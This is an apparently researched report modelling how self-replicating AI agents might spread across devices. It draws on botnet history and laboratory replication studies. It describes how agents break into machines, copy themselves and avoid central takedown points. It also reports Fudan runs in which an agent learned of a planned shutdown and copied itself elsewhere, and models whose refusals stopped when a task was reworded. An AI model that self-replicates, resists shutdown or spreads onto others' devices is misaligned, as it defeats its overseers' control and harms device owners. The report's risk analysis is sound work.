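where *K* is the number of devices the agents could infect. Suppose that *K* is 10 million and *b* is still 0.23. If infections last ten days, the population levels off at about 5.7 million. A device that someone resets then stays clean for about a week, on average, before another device reinfects it. If infections last five days, the population levels off at about 1.3 million, and if they last less than 4.3 days it disappears. So defenders who fall just short of the threshold still cut the population a lot, but they never get to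 stop working.

Owners rarely restart televisions and cameras, and patch them even less often. In *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* (Barrett, 2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier points out that many of these devices cannot be patched, so the only remedy is to replace them. Replacement might take years, so it adds almost nothing to the clean-up rate *c* on a scale of days.

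Internet providers can act much faster. They can limit an infected customer's connection to a short list of safe sites, as they did with some success against Mirai, which stops the device from infecting others even before anyone cleans it. Containing the spread then depends on the time from infection to restriction. A provider that takes three days to recognise an infection and three more to act is too slow for a population that doubles every three days.

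Clean-up also has to continue for as long as people release new infections. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models AI agents that turn rogue, and allows for agents that do so without contact with another rogue agent. If a constant inflow is added to the equation, the population never reaches zero. For example, if people release ten new infections a day, *c* is 0.33 and *b* is 0.23, about 100 infected devices remain indefinitely. Defenders can tolerate 100 infected devices, but only if they keep *c* at 0.33. Some inflow seems likely with open-weight models.

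### Having no server to seize

Police usually beat a botnet by seizing the servers that control it rather than by cleaning one device at a time. Many botnets take their orders from a few servers, so seizing those servers cuts off every infected device at once. The devices stay infected but idle, and if the same servers also handed out the malware, new infections stop too. In the model, *b* falls to zero, and any clean-up rate is then enough to shrink the population. If infections last a month on average and *b* is 0.23, the population doubles every three and a half days despite the clean-up. Once *b* is zero, the same clean-up rate reduces a million infected devices to a thousand in about seven months.

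Agents that carry their own model and make their own decisions don't need such a server. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a working example on a test network. The worm runs an open-weight model on computers it has broken into, so AI companies' central controls don't apply to it, according to the team's summary on CleverHans. Defenders can't set *b* to zero, so they have to clean up faster than the worm spreads.

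Some botnets, including the Storm Worm's, have already operated without a central control point by passing orders from one infected machine to another. AI agents may find it hard to avoid central points altogether, since the easiest way to run a capable model is through a commercial provider. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a replicator that would steal people's login details for such services. It would need very little from the devices it infected, but a provider could spot the stolen accounts and close them.

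*personality self replicators* considers an even lighter design, in which the agent is about 50 kilobytes of text that sets how an existing model behaves. Copying that text takes a fraction of a second, whereas copying a model means moving many gigabytes, so *b* could be far higher. But as long as the text depends on a model that only a few companies offer, those companies could stop all the copies together.

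AI agents would be much harder to detect if they moved away from commercial providers. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety about how to detect AI systems outside human control. They concluded that traffic to the providers is the most reliable place to look, because a few companies run most of the strongest models. An agent that runs entirely on local machines leaves far fewer traces for outsiders. The researchers rate the chance of spotting an agent as it copies itself across infrastructure as low, unless regulators can see the infrastructure companies' private data.

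The worm on the test network can't be shut down from a single point, but some of its machines matter more than others. Those with graphics processors do the reasoning for cheaper devices, such as cameras, that can't run the model. Cleaning the machines with graphics processors first would therefore do much more damage to the worm than cleaning the same number of cameras.

### What AI changes in the equation

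An AI agent that can work out how to use unfamiliar devices raises *K*, the number of devices it can reach. A 9-billion-parameter model that Zhou and Freeman tested got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. Adaptation also makes patching less effective, since fixing one flaw doesn't stop an agent that can look for another. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) argues that a worm able to exploit newly published flaws within days could outpace most organisations' patching.

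However, the need for memory and computing power limits which devices an AI system could use. The television boxes in the Anthropic experiments had 4 gigabytes of memory, which Tom's Hardware calls a relative luxury for such cheap devices. Many cameras and appliances have much less, so they could run at most the small coordination tool that Bailey expects.

Hardware also limits *b*. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that setting up a model on each new device would take 28 to 51 hours for a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one. Infected devices would work in parallel, so if each one set up another every 28 hours, one device would become two million in about 24 days. Tom's Hardware is sceptical because it adds up the setup time for all two million devices, which comes to about 6,300 years of agents' work even at 28 hours each.

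A better objection is that a cheap box can't run the larger model alone. In the experiments, 15 boxes had to share it. If a group of 15 added boxes one at a time, at 71 to 150 hours each, it would take 44 to 94 days to assemble a second group. Defenders would then win if the average infection lasted less than about two months at the faster speed, or four and a half at the slower. The agents might get faster by learning. Barrett reports that copies did better at the set-up when earlier copies left them notes, and a group that had worked out the procedure once could presumably repeat it more quickly. Zhou and Freeman estimate a doubling time of "days", which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction on real devices.

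If an AI agent needs days to set up each device but only minutes to find one, patching wouldn't slow its growth much until few targets were left. In the standard model, patching half of the vulnerable devices halves the infection rate because half of the worm's attempts now fail, but this assumes that the worm spends its time searching for targets. The agent would lose little time to the extra searching. Patching would still lower the maximum number of devices it could infect, but defenders would have to rely more on finding and disconnecting the infected ones.

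Spreading AI agents should be easier to find than ordinary malware because they have to move large files. The signs TechRadar lists are multi-gigabyte downloads to newly infected devices and heavy traffic between machines that wouldn't normally communicate. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect very large transfers to stand out on a monitored company network. But few people monitor their home network, and a download of several gigabytes to a television box looks a lot like a film. An agent could also hide its files by sending them slowly, but this would slow its spread, lowering *b*.

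### What nobody has measured

These calculations use assumed values of *b*, *c* and *K*, because Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed real case of an AI system operating outside human control when they wrote in June 2026. Laboratory tests give some idea of *b*. The adaptive worm spread to about 20 machines in seven days, a doubling time of about 1.6 days if growth was steady. But the test network was small and isolated, and tests like this can't show how quickly real owners, companies and internet providers would react.

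The value of *c* is therefore the biggest gap, and published models rely on guesses for it. *AgentWorm* (2026), which models an attack that spreads between AI agents, assumes that occasional manual checks clear 5% of infections in each round of interaction. With that figure, its infection rate is 21 to 32 times the clean-up rate, and over 95% of agents stay infected. To reach the threshold, people would have to clear roughly 66% to 81% of infections per round. That would be hard for occasional checks but perhaps easy for an automatic filter, so the model's result depends on a clean-up rate that nobody has observed.

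Averages may also hide large differences between agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated a malicious message spreading among AI agents and found that each agent infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. Blocking a quarter to a half of those transmissions would have stopped the growth. But a few agents did most of the spreading, and one infected 19 others. If real devices are similar, defenders need much less effort than the average suggests when they can identify the biggest spreaders, but could fail despite a good average if they miss one.

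Neither rate would stay constant in practice. People put more effort into clean-up once an outbreak makes the news, which raises *c*, and an agent that notices the clean-up might change how it spreads or hides. Nobody knows which side would adapt faster, how often agents would reinfect a device after its owner had reset it, or how many customers internet providers would be willing to cut off.

Even with perfect measurements, defenders would know only whether the population lasts and how large it gets, while the harm depends on what the devices do. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that two million infected boxes, about the size of the Kimwolf botnet at its peak, would supply only as much computing power for running models as about 40 high-end AI chips of an older generation. A population like that might survive for years and do little beyond sending spam. Clean-up might outpace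 the spread of a data-destroying worm within a week, but the worm could still cost billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti therefore base their damage estimates on how many attackers could build such a worm and how much each attack would destroy, without using a growth rate for individual outbreaks.

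## What past botnets and worms cost and how long they lasted

Halstead and Righetti can leave out a growth rate because they can estimate the damage of the next worm from the damage of earlier ones. Forecasters call this kind of evidence a base rate, meaning how often something happened in similar past cases and how bad it was. The record of ordinary malware is most useful on two questions that scenarios and growth models don't answer: whether real clean-up efforts remove the malware completely, and how steady losses compare with those from the worst single attack.

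### How long botnets last

The Conficker worm appeared in late 2008 and spread between Windows computers without any action by their owners. It infected about 10 million of them, although Microsoft had already published a patch. Security companies and researchers worked together to register or block the web addresses where the worm looked for instructions. Its makers, a Ukrainian criminal group, lost contact with most of the machines and eventually abandoned the botnet.

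*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million computers were still infected six years later. It compared countries and found no visible benefit from the national centres that some governments had set up to help people clean their machines. If infections fell from 10 million to one million in six years, they halved about every 22 months, a net decline of about 0.1% a day. Infections that last a month on average, as in one of the examples above, disappear at about 3% a day. The comparison is a little unfair, because the worm kept copying itself while owners cleaned their machines, and few people were trying hard to remove a botnet that was no longer in use.

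Mirai lasted in a different way, by reinfecting devices soon after their owners restarted them. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) covers seven months of its activity. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000, and later peaked at about 600,000. Because of the reinfections, the plateau looks much like the one in the growth model where devices keep returning to the pool.

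The three young men who wrote Mirai at first wanted to attack Minecraft servers and sell protection against such attacks. In September 2016, with the police investigating, they published the code to hide their part in it. The FBI identified them anyway, but by then anyone could build a botnet from the code. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (2026) describes a new botnet that, ten years later, reuses Mirai's code for flooding targets with traffic. One of the security flaws it tries to exploit dates from 2007.

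Police had more success with Emotet, at least for a while. It began in 2014 as software for stealing bank logins, and its operators later sold other gangs access to infected computers, often for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. US prosecutors counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. That January, police from eight countries seized the control servers, and in April they used them to remove the malware from infected machines. Together, these steps brought both the number of infected devices and the rate of new infections close to zero. But the code still existed, and by November Emotet was back because another gang's botnet had started installing new copies on computers it already controlled.

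Kimwolf is the most recent of these cases. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026), its operators used an older botnet, Aisuru, to start spreading it in October 2025. Unlike Aisuru, Kimwolf could reach devices behind a home router, which outsiders normally can't contact. By early January 2026 it had more than two million devices, most of them cheap Android television boxes.

Defenders had begun to attack Kimwolf's control servers by then. Its developers responded to a round of takedowns in December 2025 with a version that finds its current server through a record on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that police cannot edit. It also keeps a hidden address on the Tor anonymity network in reserve. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, discovered this version on 3 February 2026. The security firm Synthient had also published the flaw that Kimwolf used to spread,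 which slowed the botnet somewhat. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026) reported in January that defenders had cut off more than 550 control servers of the two botnets in four months. The operators then moved some traffic to another anonymity network, I2P, and disrupted it for ordinary users, as KrebsOnSecurity described in February.

On 19 March, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the servers behind Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, according to KrebsOnSecurity. But Bada (2026) reported in August, in *Boîtiers Android TV*, that version 7 of the malware had been running since February. It isn't clear who operates it now. Kimwolf may well be much smaller than it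 was, since the survival of one version doesn't mean that two million devices are still infected.

Other operators want the same devices. The day after the March operation, FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) described a new botnet already emerging. In November, Google and its partners broke up a network of 1.3 million Android television boxes whose makers had shipped them with malicious software, according to KrebsOnSecurity. A factory reset presumably restores the software.

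All four botnets outlasted the first serious attempt to stop them, but these famous cases are a biased sample because people remember the botnets that came back. GameOver Zeus never regained anything like its old size after police and companies broke it up in 2014, even though it had no single control server, like the Storm Worm's botnet. The part that lasted also varied, from Conficker's infections, which remained after its operators were gone, to Mirai's code, which outlasted its original network. Only Emotet, and perhaps Kimwolf, resumed as a working criminal business, which is the kind of persistence that keeps costing victims money.

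### What a fraud botnet costs

The best official figure for the damage done by one botnet concerns 911 S5. Its operator rented out other people's home computers as relays, so that a customer's traffic seemed to come from an ordinary household. The U.S. Department of Justice says that it consisted of millions of Windows computers, which had used more than 19 million internet addresses, 613,841 of them in the United States. (A home computer's address can change many times over the years, so there were far fewer machines than addresses.)

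The indictment quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Justice Department Took Down the 911 S5 Botnet* dates the botnet's operation from 2014 to July 2022. The service closed that month and later reappeared, according to Cyber Security News' *911 S5 Botnet with 19 Million IP Addresses Dismantled & Admin Arrested*. In May 2024 the Justice Department announced the arrest of the botnet's alleged operator, YunHe Wang.

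The botnet's customers defrauded relief programmes of an estimated $5.9 billion, according to the attorney general's announcement as reported by Fortune (2024). Officials traced about 560,000 false unemployment claims to the botnet's addresses, which is around $10,500 per claim if those claims account for the whole sum. Wang allegedly earned about $99 million from subscriptions, according to The Record. That is less than two cents for every dollar customers stole. An outsider could not have judged the damage well from Wang's income or the state of the infected computers.

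The official figure of $5.9 billion in losses from 911 S5 also depends heavily on circumstances. During the pandemic, the US government was paying out emergency money quickly, with weak checks on claimants. The same botnet would probably have done far less damage in 2016. Some of its customers could have rented relays from a competitor, so the losses that would not have happened without 911 S5 must be lower than the official figure, perhaps by a lot.

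The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives a wider measure of steady losses, based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the center received just over a million complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion, about five times the 2020 total. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of this. The largest category was investment scams, at $8.6 billion, followed by business email fraud at $3.0 billion and fake technical support at $2.1 billion. People aged 60 or over reported $7.7 billion in losses, more than any other age group.

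In METR's scenario, rogue agents take 5% of the email fraud market and earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Five percent of the email fraud losses reported to the FBI is about $150 million. That is lower, but not drastically, considering that the FBI hears mainly from Americans and only from those who complain.

Very little of this money appears in the FBI's statistics as botnet losses. The botnet category has 715 complaints and $13.9 million in losses, less than 0.1% of the total. The estimate for 911 S5 is more than 400 times as large. Part of the gap comes from the unusual pandemic losses, but much of it comes from how people report crime. Someone whose television box relays a fraudster's traffic usually doesn't lose anything or notice. The fraud victim sees a fake investment site or a false invoice and reports that.

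The botnet category greatly understates what botnets cost, and the fraud total greatly overstates it, because most fraud doesn't need a botnet. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes them largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to write the messages. A botnet can hide where such messages come from, but the scam depends on people who persuade victims over weeks or months.

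Nobody knows how many victims never report a crime, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). The Consumer Federation of America adjusts for unreported crime and estimates the true American loss for 2025 at $148.2 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation's total and its figures for cryptocurrency losses and AI-enabled fraud are each about 7.1 times the matching FBI number, so it seems to assume that victims report about one dollar in seven whatever the crime. Victims of large thefts are probably more likely to report them than victims of small ones, in which case the multiplier is too high.

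### What the worst worms cost

Halstead and Righetti think the two worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, may be the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. They put WannaCry at about $1 billion and NotPetya at about $10 billion. Their total of about $11 billion is lower than the figure of just over $14 billion given earlier for the pair. Among other large attacks, the costliest that a 2020 US government review found was the theft of federal personnel records, at $760 million.

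The NotPetya figure comes mainly from Crosignani and colleagues (2023), who added up the losses reported by eight large firms outside Ukraine, including Merck, FedEx and Maersk, and got $1.8 billion. They then compared the firms' customers with similar companies that had no affected supplier, and found that the customers had lost about $7.3 billion. The total of $9.1 billion may be too high, because some of the lost sales went to rivals or were only delayed. It may also be too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, although three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. A rougher method, which scales up a Ukrainian minister's estimate, gives $2.6 billion.

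The estimate for WannaCry is even weaker. If each of its 230,000 infections had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, the total would be about $4 billion. Halstead and Righetti treat this as an upper limit because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. Scaling up from the English health service's losses gives about $1 billion, but the two published figures for those losses are £5.9 million and £92 million.

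Both worms could easily have done more harm. Before encrypting a computer's files, WannaCry checked whether a web address made of random characters led to a live page, and it stopped if it did. About seven hours into the attack, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed the address and registered it for a small fee, which stopped most of the damage. Nobody is sure why the check was in the code. Hutchins suspects from other signs that the worm got out before its makers had finished it. NotPetya's Russian makers had tried to limit it to Ukraine, but it still came close to wiping all of Maersk's data. A copy survived on one server in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline just before the attack.

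Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worst plausible better-built versions of the 2017 worms would have caused around $100 billion in damage. WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours when Hutchins stopped it. By simple extrapolation, another 13 hours would have brought it to all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers, and the damage to $3.9 trillion. Halstead and Righetti reject that figure because companies would have unplugged their machines and growth would have slowed as targets ran out. Also, a firm that has lost a tenth of its computers has often stopped work already, so losing the rest adds less damage. Their estimate also draws on scenarios by the insurance market Lloyd's, in which a worm infects tens of millions of computers and causes losses of $85 billion to $193 billion.

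Damage estimates for older attacks are much less trusted. The best list of past attacks, by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, puts the damage at $65 billion for the SoBig worm of 2003 and $67 billion for MyDoom in 2004, which would make each several times as costly as NotPetya. Johansmeyer also doubts these numbers, because the original sources rarely explain their methods. At a congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for SoBig alone ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. One source puts the damage from the Melissa worm at more than $1 billion, while its author admitted in a plea agreement to more than $80 million.

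Many of the largest damage estimates originated with one security firm, mi2g, which kept its model secret and gained publicity from alarming results. Its data imply that damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of American organisations found a 1.6-fold rise over the same period. If damage had grown 1.6-fold from mi2g's 1999 figure, the 2003 total would have been about $4 billion instead of the $120 billion mi2g reported. Halstead and Righetti wouldn't be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were ten or more times too high.

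The faulty security update that CrowdStrike released in July 2024 is a useful comparison from outside crime. It crashed customers' Windows computers, kept them from restarting, and grounded flights. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines went down, more than ten times as many as NotPetya hit. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

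Even if the worldwide loss was twice that, it came to less than $1,300 per machine, against about $17,000 for NotPetya. The most likely reason is that the update destroyed no data, so a repaired computer was as good as before. The outage also supports Madduluri's argument that attackers needn't break into the whole internet to have a global effect. One trusted supplier's update reached 8.5 million computers in little more than an hour, and NotPetya got into Maersk through Ukrainian accounting software on a single machine.

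### A year of fraud against the worst worm

The table compares one year of reported fraud with the most expensive worm. The last row gives a high estimate for each kind of harm.

| | Fraud reported to the FBI in 2025 | NotPetya, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $17.7 billion | About $10 billion |
| Where | Mainly the United States | Worldwide, with most infections in Ukraine |
| Time | A whole year, with losses rising every year since 2020 | Hours to spread, weeks to repair |
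| Cases | 452,868 complaints | About 670,000 computers |
| Average loss | About $39,000 per complaint | About $17,000 per computer |
| High estimate | $148 billion for all internet crime in the year (Consumer Federation of America) | About $100 billion for a worse version (Halstead and Righetti) |

By this comparison, Americans lose more to internet fraud every year than the whole world lost to NotPetya, the worst worm on record. The two totals measure somewhat different things. Fraud transfers money to someone else who can spend it, while most of NotPetya's cost was work that never got done and machines that people had to replace. Dollar totals also don't show who bears the loss. Halstead and Righetti note that a given loss hurts more in Ukraine, where incomes in 2017 were a tenth or less of those in the other countries NotPetya hit. The same reasoning applies to a pensioner who loses $39,000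 of savings.

The larger problem is that the fraud column combines thousands of separate operations, while Halstead and Righetti rank types of attack. They see more scope for harm in an attack that damages every machine it infects than in a botnet whose traffic floods seriously damage only some targets.

The ranking seems right for that kind of botnet. Sony put its lost revenue from the Mirai attack at about $2.7 million, Engadget reports. According to Akamai, which helps absorb such attacks, those by Kimwolf and the three botnets that police dismantled with it exceeded 30 terabits per second, a record, and some came with demands for money. Yet TechNadu's *Canadian Administrator Arrested Following KimWolf DDoS Botnet Takedown* reports losses above $1 million for several companies from more than 25,000 Kimwolf attack commands. Those commands would have had to cause an average of $400,000 of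 damage each to match NotPetya.

The ranking is harder to defend for botnets whose operators rent them out for fraud, a use that Halstead and Righetti don't discuss. The $5.9 billion attributed to 911 S5 is more than half of NotPetya's cost and several times WannaCry's. It averages about $0.7 billion a year over the eight and a half years covered by the indictment. NotPetya and WannaCry, the only major data-destroying worms from 2009 to 2025, together cost about $11 billion, which is also about $0.7 billion a year over those 16 years. The two averages are comparable only if the official figure for 911 S5 is right and the botnet's customers could not have stolen the money without it.

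The worst worm could still do more damage than the worst botnet. No known botnet has done close to $100 billion of damage, and it's hard to see how one could do so suddenly through fraud, because each theft needs somebody to pay, whereas a worm can wipe disks without the victim's cooperation.

The price of 911 S5 also suggests that AI would add less to the harm from fraud botnets than to the harm from worms. Customers paid about $99 million for access that helped them steal $5.9 billion. Access was so cheap compared with the thefts that an AI agent that made hijacked computers even cheaper would hardly have changed what customers could steal. Data-destroying worms are rare mainly because very few people can write software that breaks into machines, and AI might remove that obstacle. AI could add more to fraud by helping criminals persuade victims. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints in 2025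 that involved AI, with losses of $893 million.

### How far the record applies to AI agents

Estimates of how often such worms occur rely on very few cases. Halstead and Righetti count two data-destroying worms since 2009 that cost at least $1 billion, or about a 13% chance a year. But the two, WannaCry and NotPetya, were hardly independent. Both used tools for breaking into Windows computers that the US National Security Agency had built and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. The attackers used them within two months. If the relevant event is a leak of such tools, it happened once in 16 years, or about 6% a year. Neither rate is much of a guide to a future in which people could get equally good tools from an AI model without waiting for a leak.

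The evidence on persistence probably carries over better to AI agents, because much of it concerns the victims' behaviour rather than the malware's abilities. People left Conficker on their computers for six years and still own routers with flaws from 2007, and they would be no quicker to clean a device that an AI agent had taken over. Kimwolf's developers took at most about two months to respond to the December takedowns with a new design, and an agent might do the same in hours. But Lee describes agents as constrained by their need for costly computing power, which neither Mirai nor Kimwolf depended on. Bailey expects AI to change the economics between attackers and defenders rather than to produce new kinds of attack.

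The low damage from past botnets is a less reliable guide, because it partly reflects what their owners wanted. Criminals who rent out infected devices need those devices to keep working. Conficker's makers controlled about 10 million computers but never used them for a major attack because they feared prosecution. A list of damages doesn't distinguish botnets whose owners held back from botnets that could do little harm. An owner with similar fears and profit motives would probably show the same restraint with an AI-run botnet, but nothing in the record indicates how an agent without an owner would use 10 million computers.

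## Laboratory tests of AI systems that copy themselves

To misuse 10 million computers, an AI agent would first have to get onto them, and the record of ordinary malware doesn't show whether it could. Since early 2025, several research groups have directly tested parts of this ability. They put an AI model on an isolated network, tell it to set up a copy of itself or of another model on a new machine, and count how often it succeeds. The best-known success rates, such as 81% and 73.8%, are hard to compare because each team did a different part of the work for the model.

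### Copying to a machine that is already open

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave 32 AI systems ten attempts each to create a running copy of themselves on another machine. Each system combined an open-weight model with a harness, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results. The instructions set the goal but not the method. An attempt succeeded if the copy ran independently of the original and answered messages. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, published in March 2025, reports that 11 of the 32 systems succeeded.

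Larger models generally did better. The success rate was 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters and 70% for one with 123 billion. But with only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

The agents didn't have to hack anyone, because the Fudan team defined self-replication as copying to a device that the system can already use. An agent still had to find its own files, move them, install missing software and start everything with the right settings. This system administration takes planning and patience, but company technicians do it every day.

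OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models on related tasks and concluded that the risk was minimal. Pan and colleagues object that neither company published enough detail about its harness for others to repeat the tests, and that a model which fails in one set-up may succeed in a slightly different one. In any test of this kind, a failure may be due to the harness, so it is weaker evidence than a success.

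In some of the Fudan team's runs, an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down and copied itself elsewhere first. In others, the researchers told the agent to avoid termination, and it found ways to do so. These runs show that such behaviour can happen, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, which separately tests each of the abilities that replication requires. Black and colleagues ran five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 groups. They concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but succeeded at many of the components and were improving quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the five, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*).

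That score overstates how reliably models succeed, because a model gets credit if any of ten attempts works. A model that succeeds once in 15 tries would score about 50%. Scoring the four abilities separately also hides how hard it is to perform them all in a row. An agent that succeeded at each one half the time would succeed at all four only about 6% of the time, if the steps are independent.

RepliBench's findings on early-2025 models are now out of date. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rates on AISI's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. In December 2025, AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers.

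### Breaking in first

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, added a break-in to the copying test. In May 2026, Air and colleagues published results from over 1,000 runs in which an agent received a single instruction to break into a particular web server and leave a working copy of an AI model running on it. The table gives the main results, and its last column counts the runs in which the model refused, which the published success rates exclude.

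| Model | What it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A different, open-weight model | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5.4 | A different, open-weight model | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |

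Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are closed models and could not copy themselves, so both installed the larger Qwen model instead. The 81% therefore measures how well a strong model can install a weaker one on someone else's machine. A criminal might well want that, but it would not help an agent trying to escape its developer. The best result for actual self-replication is 33%, achieved by the smaller Qwen model.

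Whether to count refusals depends on the kind of user being considered. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, which would put off a casual user. A determined attacker would keep trying, and the researchers found that the Qwen models refused inconsistently and often stopped refusing when the task was reworded. The figures that exclude refusals are therefore the better guide to what a skilled and malicious person could do.

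The success rate rose from 6% to 81% because the models got better at system administration, the skill that the Fudan team had tested. Hacking ability had little to do with it. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but left a working copy in only two. It mostly failed to move the model's files. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, usually left a working copy.

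The researchers had made the hacking easy. Each target had one simple flaw, had no firewall or intrusion detection, and stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. The instruction also named the target. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who called such test environments "soft jelly". O'Reilly expected a much less frightening result in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

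Air and colleagues concede most of this. Their agents could only use machines with powerful graphics processors, and they think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding such machines that are reachable and badly protected. However, their smaller models run on a single processor that rents for one or two dollars an hour, and each new generation of models needs less hardware for the same result.

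In one of the study's tests, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model one instruction on the first. The model broke into the second machine and installed a full copy of itself, and that copy attacked the third. After 2 hours and 41 minutes, the fourth machine was running a working copy. No one intervened during the test, but the researchers had set up each machine in advance so that the instruction led to the next target.

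The larger Qwen model's success rate fell along the chain, from 19% against the first target to 9% against the second and 6% against the third, excluding refusals. If each copy had only one try, about one launch in a thousand would complete all three steps. A real worm, however, could keep trying. At 6%, a copy needs about 17 tries for each success, and a successful attempt takes 30 to 60 minutes. If failures take as long, a copy would produce a successor every 8 to 17 hours.

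Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, so each copy could produce 14 or more successors before anyone noticed it. The infection rate in the growth model would then be far above the clean-up rate. But the calculation assumes an endless supply of targets as vulnerable as those in the test, and a shortage of such targets would probably stop the spread long before the 6% success rate did.

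### The Toronto worm

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 paper by a team led from the University of Toronto, describes a worm that had to find its own way around a network of 33 machines. The machines included Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices, and the team had given them common real-world weaknesses. The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening.

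On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines in a week and copied itself to 20.4 of them. Its copies also copied themselves, reaching 5.1 generations on average and seven at most.

The 73.8% figure reported in the press seems to be the share of correctly identified weaknesses that the worm used to take control of a machine. The preprint presents it as the share of the network that the worm exploited, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses that the worm correctly identified, gives 73.8%. The relevant figure for spread is the 61.8% of machines that ended up with a copy.

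Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, reports success rates of about 80% for finding a weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for copying. Multiplied together, these give a success rate of about 37% for a complete attack. This is compatible with the worm reaching 62% of the machines, because it had a week and could try again. Two independent attempts would succeed at least once about 60% of the time.

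The Toronto worm's copying rate of 88% was much higher than the rate in Palisade's test, where the larger Qwen model took full control of the first target in 30 runs but finished copying itself in only nine of them (30%). The worm did better because, as Clark notes, the team had given it ready-made tools for this step. Such tools have to be written only once, so the step is a weak barrier against a criminal who can program, though it may still be a real one for an agent without human help.

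Models small enough to run on one graphics processor lack detailed technical knowledge and lose track of long tasks, so the Toronto team's harness gave the worm's model relevant facts when it needed them. With this help, the worm read published advisories and exploited three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended.

The Toronto result suggests that a replicator aimed at common, well-documented weaknesses doesn't need one of the largest models. This weakens a common objection, that the models able to hack well are too big to copy themselves to other machines. Live Science quotes one expert, Watkins, as saying that self-replication by a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos is not currently feasible because of the resources it needs, and that is very likely true of the largest models.

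The team left out anything that would help the worm hide, partly to keep the prototype from being useful to criminals. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the worm would do on a monitored network. An ordinary security team might have noticed it on the first day, but a criminal would have designed it to attract less attention. David Lie, a Toronto professor who did not take part in the study, told Scientific American that it was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures quickly.

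### Anthropic's television boxes

Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm both needed machines with good graphics processors, which are scarce and which their owners usually want to use. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a study by Zhou and Freeman of whether a replicator could run on the cheap devices that botnets already infect. They tested the hardware, the set-up and the spread in separate experiments.

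The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes at about $55 each, or $825 in total. They split a 26-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family across the boxes, so that each did a small part of the work. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 25,000 words a day.

At 0.39 tokens a second, an agent generates about 34,000 tokens a day, but it gets through a lot of text as it plans, issues commands and reads the results. Work that would take minutes in a data centre therefore takes a day, which is why the estimated set-up times for new devices run to days.

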